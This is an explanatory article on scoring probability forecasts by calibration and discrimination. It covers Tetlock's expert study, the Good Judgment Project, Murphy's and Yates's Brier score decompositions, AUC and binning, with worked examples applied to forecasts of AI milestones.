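# Calibration and discrimination in scoring forecasts of AI progress

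## Tetlock's two measures of a good forecaster

Calibration and discrimination are two measures of how good a set of probability forecasts is. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% will happen. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, used both measures to grade political experts whose predictions he had collected since the 1980s. Forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) also state probabilities, such as the chance that an AI system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a given year. Many of the dates in these forecasts have passed, so the forecasts can be scored on the same two measures.

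Imagine a city where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster there who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration, because it does rain on half of the days to which she gave 50%. She is also useless, since nobody can tell from her forecast whether to carry an umbrella today. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, use this case to show that good calibration can go with no discrimination at all. (They call discrimination "resolution", as many papers do, although forecasters also use that word for the settling of a question.)

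A forecaster can also have perfect discrimination and terrible calibration. Suppose a rival in the same city says 40% on every day that turns out wet and 30% on every day that turns out dry. His calibration is terrible because it rains on all of his 40% days and none of his 30% days. Yet his discrimination is perfect, and anyone who noticed the pattern could read "40%" as "rain" and "30%" as "dry" and be right every day.

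The forecaster who always says 50% is reporting the base rate, the share of questions in a set on which the event happened. A base rate is easy to find, and a forecaster who repeats it will be well calibrated without knowing anything about the particular day. The base rate also affects how hard the questions are. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) points out that rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more.

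Most forecasting tournaments rank people by a single number, the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain scores 0.25. One who says 40% before every wet day and 30% before every dry day discriminates perfectly, but he scores 0.36 on wet days and 0.09 on dry ones. His average of 0.225 is only slightly better than 0.25. A third forecaster, who says either 80% or 20% and is well calibrated, scores 0.16.

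The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. Her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70%, and 0.25 if she reports either 90% or 50%. A score that used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, would reward her for exaggerating, because her expected score would be 0.42 if she reported 70% and 0.30 if she reported 100%.

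### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock published his first large set of results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In its opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he complains that the two sides in a political dispute each insist on scoring their own performance, and he proposes common tests for both. He writes that good judges should both "get it right" and "think the right way". He uses calibration and discrimination to test whether they get it right, and tests how they think separately, for instance by checking whether they changed their beliefs when events surprised them.

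Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and about twelve years of experience. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth falling below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10 so that the ratings added up to 10. Each expert answered about countries inside and outside their own field. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reports learning from Tetlock that the forecasts scored as short-term looked one or two years ahead, and the long-term ones mostly three to five.

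Some accounts of the study give its size as about 28,000 predictions, and others as more than 82,000. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report 82,361 forecasts. Tetlock's own later figure, in Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), *Forecasting Tournaments*, is about 29,000. The larger number probably counts every probability, and the smaller one every question answered. A three-way question produces three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. Some questions had only two outcomes, which raises the number of answered questions towards 28,000 or 29,000.

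Tetlock compared the experts with statistical models of varying sophistication and with a "dart-throwing chimp", a forecaster who gives every possible outcome the same odds, such as one third each on a three-way question. He also used a questionnaire to divide the experts by thinking style, with labels borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" know many small things, combine them as the case requires, and doubt their own forecasting ability. The scores below, where higher is better, come from *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an Overcoming Bias blog post that draws on the book.

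| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Models using the base rate of the recent past | −0.045 and −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Equal odds (the chimp) | −0.01 |
| All experts together | 0.00 |
| Base rate of the forecast period itself | 0.00 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Extrapolation of each country's own trend | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |

These numbers are consistent with each score being discrimination minus miscalibration. Miscalibration is the part of the Brier score that measures failure of calibration, and 0 is perfect. A method that always states the true base rate has no miscalibration and no discrimination, and it scores exactly 0.00, though no one could have used it at the time because it requires knowing how the period turned out. The chimp gives every outcome the same probability, so it has no discrimination either, and its −0.01 must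 come from miscalibration alone. Muehlhauser cites the book's explanation that this figure means an average gap of about ten percentage points between stated probabilities and real frequencies.

The experts also scored 0.00, but they did discriminate. Overcoming Bias reports that their forecasts explained under 7% of the variation in outcomes for the worst hedgehogs and 20% for the best foxes. Since they only matched the base rate overall, their miscalibration must have cancelled out their discrimination. As a rough illustration, an event that happens one time in three has a variance of 0.22. An expert who explained a tenth of that would have a discrimination of about 0.02, so a net score of zero implies a miscalibration of 0.02, twice the chimp's. This is the first large recorded case of forecasters who were better than chance at telling likely events from unlikely ones but worse than chance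 at assigning probabilities to them.

The errors in the experts' probabilities were mostly overconfidence. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events to which experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. A review of *Superforecasting*, which Tetlock later wrote with Dan Gardner, reports that about 15% of the events that experts had given little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of their sure things did not. Moore and colleagues put the average overconfidence in the 2005 study at 12 percentage points. It was over 20 points when experts made long-term forecasts inside their own field, and only about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside it. Knowledge of a subject seems to have raised confidence more than accuracy, especially in long-term forecasts.

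According to Collins, the foxes did better than the hedgehogs on both measures. Tetlock found that accuracy correlated most strongly with thinking style. Years of experience, education and access to classified information made no significant difference, and more famous forecasters did slightly worse. Hedgehogs did worse inside their own field than outside it, while foxes benefited from expertise.

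Collins reports, though, that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. The foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. Hedgehogs held many different big ideas, so their errors went in different directions and partly cancelled. Averaging cannot cancel an error that everyone in the group shares, such as expecting things to happen later than they do.

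Commentators disagree about how badly these results reflect on experts. Tschoegl and Armstrong take the book to show that political experts are poor forecasters who often do worse than equal odds. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. Collins explains that the answer options already excluded absurdities, such as growth of a million per cent, which raised the chimp's score. He adds that Berkeley undergraduates, whom Tetlock used as a stand-in for unsophisticated forecasters, did far worse than the experts. The objection weakens the chimp as a yardstick, but it does less to defend experts against the better models, which were given the same answer options and explained 47% of the variation on average, compared with 20% for the best people.

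In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the claim that Tetlock's 2005 study showed experts to be no better than chimps. They went back to forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that ran as far as 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. The 2005 study also gave participants little reason to do their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners.

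### The Good Judgment Project

A later tournament supplied the incentives. Starting in 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had five university-based groups compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project, with thousands of volunteers. IARPA picked questions without obvious answers, and the questions stayed open for about three months on average. Participants could revise their forecasts at any time and saw their Brier scores.

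Mellers and colleagues ran experiments during the first two years, which covered 199 questions. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or about 45 minutes of it, and to work alone or in online teams. The more effective of two training courses taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The first superforecasters were the 60 best performers of the first year, the top 2%, whom the researchers put into five teams for the second year.

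Training improved both calibration and discrimination in each of the two years. Working in a team improved discrimination in both years, and calibration in the second. The superforecasters did better on both measures than people who had received training and worked in ordinary teams. Mellers and colleagues attribute much of the superforecasters' accuracy to discrimination, but the lead over trained teams was statistically clearer in calibration, with a t-value (the size of a difference relative to its noise) of 11.0, against 4.1 for discrimination.

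The effect on overall accuracy was large. Mellers and colleagues used the 0-to-2 form of the Brier score, which on a yes-or-no question is double the 0-to-1 form, so always saying 50% scores 0.5. In the second year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 in the first week of a question, hardly better than always saying 50%. Trained people working alone averaged 0.42, trained teams 0.40 and superforecasters 0.25. By the last week, when much more was known, the same four groups averaged 0.26, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.07. The main results held under two other proper scoring rules.

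Superforecasters led partly because they worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 for ordinary team members. They were also not selected at random, so the comparison mixes the effect of elite teams with the talent of the people in them. Luck explains little of their lead. If it had been decisive, the top 2% of one year would have fallen back towards the average in the next, but Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that this did not happen in either of two consecutive years. Some individuals did drop out of the top group, with roughly 70% keeping their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo (2019) in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

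Moore and colleagues measured overconfidence in three years of forecasts, excluding those by superforecasters. The data contained 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. For each forecast, they took the outcome the person thought most likely and the probability the person gave it. Confidence is the average of those probabilities, the hit rate is the share of those outcomes that came true, and overconfidence is confidence minus the hit rate.

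| Condition | Confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Moore and colleagues summarise this as overconfidence of about 3%, which training and teams together cut to 1%. Across all forecasts the gap was slightly smaller, with 65.4% confidence and 63.3% correct. Both figures are far below the 12 points in the 2005 study. The table also shows that training worked mainly by making people less confident, and teams mainly by making them right more often.

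The average gap was two points, but the errors were larger at the extremes. Forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time, and forecasts of complete certainty, about one in thirteen of the total, came true only 84% of the time. Mellers and colleagues found that in the first two years, forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, against about 90% for those made in the last fifth. The early forecasts are the better guide to how reliable any forecast made long before the event will be.

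Practice did not remove the remaining overconfidence. People in their third year of the tournament were no better calibrated than people in their first. Moore and colleagues suspect that calibration was so good from the beginning because of the clear scoring and regular feedback, but they could not test this because they did not vary either one.

### What "accurate but miscalibrated" can mean

The phrase "accurate but miscalibrated" covers several different forecasters, and the differences matter because each one needs a different remedy.

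A forecaster can have a good overall Brier score even if her probabilities are consistently too low or too high, and a reader who saw only that score would have no reason to suspect the bias. Suppose she gives 70% to half of the questions, where the event happens 90% of the time, and 5% to the other half, where it happens 10% of the time. Both probabilities are too low. Her average forecast is 37.5% against a base rate of 50%, a bias of minus 12.5 percentage points. Her Brier score is still 0.11, far better than the 0.25 she would get by always stating the base rate and not much worse than the 0.09 she would get with the correct probabilities. Her score is good because she separates the two groups of questions so well.

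The phrase can also mean that a forecaster ranks events correctly but attaches the wrong probabilities to them. The clearest example is the man who says 40% before rain and 30% before dry weather, whose Brier score of 0.225 makes him look almost unskilled. A measure that uses only the ranking shows his skill. The usual one is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking like his gives 1. Tetlock and colleagues' 2014 article cites a proposal by Mark Steyvers and others to prefer AUC to the Brier score because AUC assumes only that a higher probability means a more likely event. But AUC cannot detect his miscalibration, and would still give him 1 if he said 99% before rain and 98% before dry weather. The experts of 2005 also fit this description,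 though their ranking was weak.

With dates and quantities, the phrase often refers to good central estimates with intervals that are too narrow. A forecaster might give each of twenty AI milestones (defined achievements that can be dated) a median date, which the milestone is equally likely to arrive before or after, and a range that should contain the true date with 80% probability. If ten milestones arrive before their medians and ten after, his central estimates show no bias. But if only nine arrive within their ranges, when about sixteen should have, he is badly overconfident. He needs to widen his ranges rather than move all his dates earlier or later.

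Forecasters whose ranges are too narrow also give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 on yes-or-no questions. For example, a forecaster whose range for a milestone ends in 2028, when it should have run to 2032, will call its arrival by 2028 nearly certain. Tetlock's experts made the same error when they gave a 90% probability to events that happened 70% of the time.

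## How the Brier score is computed and split in two

The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, so you can't tell from the score alone which one a forecaster lacks. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the score into a part for calibration, a part for discrimination, and a part that depends only on the questions. His method needs just the forecasts and outcomes, but it works well only when a forecaster uses the same few probabilities repeatedly.

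The score itself is older. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau because the existing ways of grading forecasters tempted them to forecast something other than what they expected. For yes-or-no questions, its 0-to-1 form is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − d)²

where N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability and d is the outcome, 1 or 0. Brier's original version was the 0-to-2 form, which adds up the squared errors on every possible answer and so counts the error on a yes-or-no question twice. His example was ten forecasts of rain that scored 0.19 on this scale, or 0.095 in the 0-to-1 form. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21.

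Brier also compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters gave a chance of rain below 20%, and half of the time when they gave 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high, and Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale.

### Murphy's split

The following derivation comes from the supplement to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a paper on teaching people to state better probabilities. It assumes that a forecaster uses only a few different probabilities, so that all the questions given the same probability form one group. For each group, p is the stated probability, q is the share of its questions on which the event happened, and w is the group's share of all the questions.

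Within a group, a fraction q of the questions scores (1 − p)² and the remaining fraction, 1 − q, scores p². The group's average score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

Adding and subtracting q² turns this into

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. Its weighted average over all the groups is the forecaster's miscalibration. The term q(1 − q) is the group's score if the forecaster had stated exactly q, and it is zero only if the event happened on all of the group's questions or on none of them.

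The next step compares each group with the base rate, b, which is the weighted average of the q values. Because Σ wq = b and Σ w(q − b)² = Σ wq² − b²,

Σ wq(1 − q) = b(1 − b) − Σ w(q − b)²

Putting the pieces together gives Murphy's split:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − b)²

or, in words, uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Murphy called miscalibration "reliability", so in his terms a forecaster with a large reliability figure is badly calibrated.

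Uncertainty, b(1 − b), is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. It is highest, at 0.25, when half of the events happen, and falls to 0.09 when one in ten happens. It is also the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate, b. Always stating another probability, c, adds (c − b)² to that score.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines two doctors who estimate the chance that their patients have a disease. The first scores 0.13 and the second a worse 0.23, but only the second does better than always giving the base rate. Among the first doctor's patients, 10% had the disease, so always saying 10% would have scored 0.09. Among the second doctor's patients, 45% had it, so always saying 45% would have scored 0.2475.

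Discrimination increases as the groups' frequencies get further from the base rate. Its formula contains q and b but not p, so it depends on how the forecaster sorted the questions into groups, not on the probability assigned to each group.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the same three parts can also be computed as differences between scores. The method first corrects the forecasts by replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency in its group. Miscalibration is the Brier score of the original forecasts minus that of the corrected ones, which is how many points the forecaster lost by stating the wrong probabilities. Discrimination is the score from always stating the base rate minus the score of the corrected forecasts, which is the most that the forecaster's sorting could have gained over the base rate.

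Siegert adds that the base rate is often too weak a comparison when events follow a trend. He tested seasonal forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a related score for forecasts of quantities. The forecasts' discrimination was 0.079 kelvin when measured against the long-run average, but only 0.043 against a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature. AI capabilities also have a strong trend, so discrimination measured against a flat base rate will probably overstate the skill of anyone who noticed that trend.

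### Three forecasters and twenty milestones

Suppose 20 AI milestones had deadlines in the past few years, and AI systems reached 10 of them in time. Forecaster A gave a 40% probability to ten of the milestones, of which 9 happened, and 10% to the other ten, of which 1 happened. Forecaster B gave 60% to ten milestones, of which 6 happened, and 40% to the other ten, of which 4 happened. Forecaster C sorted the milestones into the same two groups as A, but gave 20% to the first group and 10% to the second.

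In A's 40% group, the nine milestones that happened score (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 each, and the one that did not scores 0.4² = 0.16, for a total of 3.40. In the 10% group, the one that happened scores 0.81 and the other nine score 0.01 each, for a total of 0.90. Dividing the combined total of 4.30 by the 20 milestones gives a Brier score of 0.215.

The uncertainty in this score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Events that A forecast at 40% happened 90% of the time, so that group adds 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.9)² = 0.125 to miscalibration. Events forecast at 10% happened 10% of the time, so that group adds nothing. Both groups' frequencies are 40 points from the base rate, so discrimination is 0.4² = 0.16. Combining the terms gives the original score, 0.25 + 0.125 − 0.16 = 0.215.

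| Forecaster | Brier score | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Bias | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.215 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.16 | −25 points | 0.90 |
| B | 0.240 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.335 | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.16 | −35 points | 0.90 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A scores better than B, even though B is perfectly calibrated and A called a group of milestones unlikely when nearly all of them happened. B's probabilities do little to distinguish the milestones that will happen from those that won't. A's low probabilities add 0.125 to its Brier score, but separating the milestones into groups that happen at different rates subtracts 0.16.

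C sorts the milestones exactly as A does, yet scores worse than someone who says 50% every time. Good discrimination does not guarantee a good Brier score, because miscalibration can be larger than discrimination. C's forecasts still contain as much information as A's. Anyone who knew either forecaster's record could replace the higher number with 90% and get a score of 0.09, although this is much harder for milestones that are still open.

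The comparison with "always 50%" is a little unfair to C, since nobody knew in advance that half of the milestones would happen. Yates points out that guessing a base rate takes knowledge. For example, a banker would guess the rate of loan defaults better than a layperson. Someone who guessed 20% for every milestone would have scored 0.34, slightly worse than C.

Real people can also improve on one part of the score and not the other. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. Half of the images did, so uncertainty was 0.25, as it is for the twenty milestones. One group practised with the cautious probabilities of an AI classifier, and its average miscalibration fell from about 0.06 to 0.04. Its discrimination rose by 0.01, which was not a clear improvement over the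 other groups. These people seem to have learned mainly to be less certain, and not to read the images much better than the others.

### Bias and ranking

Murphy's miscalibration does not show the direction of a forecaster's errors. One forecaster may state probabilities that are all too low, while another is too high on some questions and too low on others, and both can end up with the same figure. Yates divides the Brier score differently:

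Brier score = uncertainty + variance of the forecasts + bias² − 2 × covariance

Bias is the average forecast minus the base rate. The covariance measures how strongly forecasts and outcomes move together. It equals uncertainty multiplied by the gap between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for events that did not.

A's average forecast is 25%, so A's bias is −25 points and the squared bias is 0.0625. A's forecasts averaged 37% for the milestones that happened and 13% for those that did not. Multiplying this difference of 0.24 by the outcome variance of 0.25 gives a covariance of 0.06. The variance of A's forecasts is 0.0225. Adding the two variances and the squared bias, then subtracting twice the covariance, gives 0.25 + 0.0225 + 0.0625 − 0.12 = 0.215, the same score as before.

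The squared bias is half of A's miscalibration. The other half arises because A's error is uneven. The 40% forecasts were 50 points too low and the 10% forecasts were right, so raising every forecast by 25 points would remove the bias but leave the first group 25 points too low and the second 25 points too high.

Overconfident forecasters like Tetlock's experts can have no bias on average and still be badly calibrated, because their errors on likely and unlikely events can cancel. Squaring also makes a bias look small. If a forecaster says 50% on average and the base rate is 40%, the squared bias is only 0.01. It is better to report the unsquared bias in percentage points, with its sign.

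Yates regarded the covariance as central to forecasting skill. Unlike Murphy's discrimination, it depends on the stated probabilities, so C's covariance is only 0.02 against A's 0.06. It is also negative when a forecaster gives higher probabilities to the milestones that happen less often. Suppose a fourth forecaster swapped A's numbers, giving 10% to the group in which nine milestones happened and 40% to the group in which one did. Murphy's discrimination would still be 0.16, because the groups are the same, but the covariance would be −0.06 and the Brier score would be 0.455.

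AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. It is computed by pairing every milestone that happened with every one that did not, which makes 10 × 10 = 100 pairs for the twenty milestones. A forecaster gets one point for each pair in which the milestone that happened had the higher probability, and half a point for a tie. A wins 81 pairs, ties 18 and loses 1, so A's AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. B wins 36, ties 48 and loses 16, which gives 0.60. C has the same order as A, so C's AUC is also 0.90, while the forecaster who swapped A's numbers gets 0.10.

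Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, point out that AUC need not be a proper scoring rule. A tournament that scored forecasts only by AUC would have no way to discourage forecasts like C's.

AUC can also show differences that the Brier score doesn't show. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (Foulley, 2021) scores a statistical model's forecasts for 384 Champions League group-stage matches. The model's forecasts of home wins and draws had the same Brier score, 0.1849, but their AUCs were 0.795 and 0.622. Draws happened in a quarter of the matches, so always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.1875, barely worse than the model. For home wins, always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.2458.

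### How tournaments combine scores

The twenty milestones each had one forecast, but in the IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, teams submitted a new forecast for each open question every day. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes how the organisers combined these forecasts into one number. They computed a Brier score for each day a question was open, averaged the daily scores within each question, and then averaged across questions.

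Averaging in two steps makes every question count equally. If a forecaster averages 0.10 on a question that was open for 100 days and 0.40 on one that was open for 10 days, the tournament score is 0.25. An average over all 110 days would be 0.13, and the short question would hardly affect it.

Daily scoring also rewards people for changing their minds early. If an event happens after 100 days, a forecaster who says 30% for the first 80 days and 90% for the last 20 scores 0.394, while one who makes the same change after 20 days scores 0.106. Scoring only final forecasts would give both 0.01.

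Some questions have several possible answers in a natural order, such as the year in which an AI system first passes a test. The ordinary Brier score ignores this order. Suppose the right answer is 2027, and two forecasters both gave 10% to 2026 and 20% to 2027. The first gave 60% to 2028 and 10% to later years, while the second gave 10% to 2028 and 60% to later years. They get the same ordinary Brier score, although the first forecaster put much more probability close to the right answer.

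The ordered Brier score fixes this by splitting the forecast into three yes-or-no questions, whether the event will happen by the end of 2026, 2027 or 2028, and averaging their scores. The forecaster who favoured 2028 gave these questions probabilities of 10%, 30% and 90%, and scores 0.17. The one who favoured later years gave them 10%, 30% and 40%, and scores 0.29.

Neither method accounts for how hard the questions are. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, note that a 90% forecast earns the same credit whether it concerns a sports match between the best and worst teams in a league or one between equals. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project could choose their questions, and about two-thirds of the possible forecaster-question pairs had no forecast. If people choose questions they find easy, they will look better than they are. Comparing people only on questions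 they all answered is fairer, but fewer such questions remain as the number of people grows.

Bo and colleagues instead used a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster at the same time. It also estimates how sharply each question separates strong forecasters from weak ones, and gives more weight to questions that separate them sharply. Their skill estimates from the first three years of the tournament predicted forecasters' Brier scores in the fourth year better than the earlier Brier scores did.

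### Four systems from the IARPA tournament

Merkle and Hartman adapted Murphy's split to this kind of scoring and applied it to four of the tournament's competing systems. Each system forecast the same 76 questions daily, for an average of 118 days per question. On the 0-to-2 scale used below, uncertainty was 0.769 for all four systems.

| System | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score (0 to 2) |
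|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.198 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.597 | 0.149 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.573 | 0.138 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.553 | 0.136 | 0.349 |

System 1 had the best discrimination but the worst calibration, and it finished last. System 4 had the best calibration but the worst discrimination, and its Brier score was almost as bad. System 2 had the best Brier score without being the best at either. The Brier scores alone would not show that System 1 needed better calibration and System 4 needed better discrimination.

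If all four systems had been perfectly calibrated and had kept their discrimination, System 1 would have scored about 0.16 and come first, and System 4 would have scored about 0.22 and come last. These are best-case scores. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns in its abstract that a split computed from a sample of forecasts overstates how much correcting them could improve the score, because the correction uses outcomes that nobody knew when the forecasts were made.

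System 1's problem may have been excessive caution. It had the highest discrimination of the four systems but the lowest covariance, at 0.387. The variance of its forecasts, calculated back from Merkle and Hartman's figures, was about 0.36, compared with 0.46 to 0.58 for the other systems. Forecaster C has the same pattern of good sorting and probabilities that are too close together.

The gaps between the systems are small, though, and the 8,968 daily forecasts per system concern only 76 outcomes. Merkle and Hartman give a 90% interval of 0.003 to 0.050 for System 2's lead over System 3 in discrimination. This interval shows only how the lead varies with the arbitrary labelling of the answers, which they shuffled 100 times, so it does not account for the chance that a different 76 questions would have changed the order of the systems.

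### Where the split breaks down

Murphy's split is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are identical. Many forecasters use numbers like 37% or 62%, so analysts usually round them or sort them into ranges called bins. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, shows that the split then needs two more terms, one for the variance of the forecasts inside each bin and one for their covariance with the outcomes. In the paper's sea temperature example, leaving out these terms made the total up to 25% too high with only a few bins.

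For forecaster A, putting all twenty forecasts into a single group gives a discrimination of 0 and a miscalibration of 0.0625, so the three parts add up to 0.3125 instead of 0.215. Using too many groups is also misleading. If A had never used the same number twice, writing 40.1%, 40.2% and so on, each milestone would be its own group, with a frequency of 0% or 100%. Discrimination would be 0.25, the highest possible, and miscalibration would be about 0.215. B would also get a discrimination of 0.25, even though B's sorting was barely better than chance.

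The choice of bins can change the parts enough to matter. Merkle and Hartman found that rounding to the nearest 5% instead of 10% raised System 2's discrimination and miscalibration by about 0.02 each, which is about the size of its lead over System 3 in discrimination. They still thought the choice unlikely to alter their conclusions, since System 2 stayed ahead on discrimination under every method they tried.

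One alternative chooses the groups automatically. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, sort the forecasts by probability and merge neighbouring groups wherever a higher probability goes with a lower observed frequency, until the frequencies never fall as the probabilities rise. This removes the analyst's discretion, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper with the same main title, treats as a serious weakness of binned measures. The result still depends on the method. For Foulley's home-win forecasts, miscalibration was 0.0035 with equal-width bins and more than three times as large, 0.0116, with automatic grouping. Both are small beside a discrimination of 0.06 to 0.07.

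A small number of questions distorts the split even when the groups are right. Suppose that B is perfectly calibrated and that the milestones are independent, which AI milestones often are not. The chance that exactly 6 of the 60% milestones and exactly 4 of the 40% milestones happen is only about one in sixteen. Over many repetitions, B's measured miscalibration would average 0.024 instead of 0, and B's measured discrimination would average 0.022 instead of 0.01. The average Brier score would still be 0.24, because the errors in the parts cancel out.

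Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that this is a general problem. On average, the standard split overstates miscalibration and understates uncertainty, while its estimate of discrimination can be biased in either direction. They offer a version with smaller biases and prove that no version can be free of them. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives formulas for estimating how much each part would vary between samples, and these estimates would be a useful addition to any published split.

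Even the total score requires many questions to distinguish forecasters whose skill differs only slightly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that it takes about 350 resolved yes-or-no questions to detect reliably that a forecaster's true Brier score is 0.02 better than a prediction market's, assuming that the forecaster and the market typically differ by 15 percentage points. By the same formula, 20 questions could reliably reveal only an advantage of about 0.08 or more, which is much larger than A's 0.025 lead over B.

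Forecasts with equal discrimination can also differ in usefulness, because discrimination reduces a whole pattern of forecasts to one number. The supplement to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* compares two perfectly calibrated systems with a discrimination of 0.083 each. The first gives 50% in two-thirds of cases and either 0% or 100% in the rest. The second always gives about 21% or 79%. A doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 25% would do better with the first system, while a doctor whose threshold is 50% would do better with the second.

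The split also depends on which outcome counts as "the event". If the question is whether it will rain, the event is obviously rain. But if a tournament asks which of two candidates will win an election, either candidate's victory could be the event, and the choice changes the base rate and with it the forecaster's calibration and discrimination. To handle this, Merkle and Hartman shuffled the labels at random many times and averaged the results, which pushes the base rate of yes-or-no questions towards 50%.

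Shuffling leaves the Brier score unchanged but changes what its two parts measure. If 5 of 20 milestones happen and a forecaster gives 25% to every one, the forecaster has no discrimination. After shuffling, about half of the forecasts become 75% forecasts that the milestone will not happen, and these come true 75% of the time, so discrimination rises to about 0.06. Shuffling also hides bias. A's forecasts are 25 points too low on average, but once half of them are about the milestone not happening, the errors go in both directions and the measured bias is close to zero.

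Questions about AI milestones rarely need this treatment, because "reached" and "not reached" are natural labels that mean the same thing on every question. Merkle and Hartman mention a similar coding for world events, which asks whether the status quo changed. The labels must stay fixed, so if a question asks whether a benchmark will remain unsolved, the analyst has to subtract the probability from 1 before combining it with the others. With consistent labels, the base rate is the share of milestones that AI systems reached in time, and a negative bias means the forecaster expected too little progress.

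## How published AI forecasts can be made scoreable

To compute a Brier score, an analyst needs a clearly defined event, a date on which to check whether it has happened, and a probability. Few published forecasts of AI progress contain all three. Many give only a date, a benchmark score or a story about the next few years, and some only state that something will happen. An analyst can turn some of these into probabilities by arithmetic. For the others, the analyst would have to make up a probability, and the resulting score would not measure the forecaster's accuracy.

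| Form of forecast | Example | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by a date | 30% that an AI system passes a given test by the end of 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| Median date with a range | Median 2030, 80% range 2028 to 2034 | Yes, after conversion | Yes, after conversion |
| Predicted benchmark value | A score of 85% at the end of 2026 | Only if it comes with a range | Partly, by comparing benchmarks |
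| Scenario | A dated account of the years to 2027 | No | Partly, from the order of events |
| Bare claim | "AGI 2027" | No | No |

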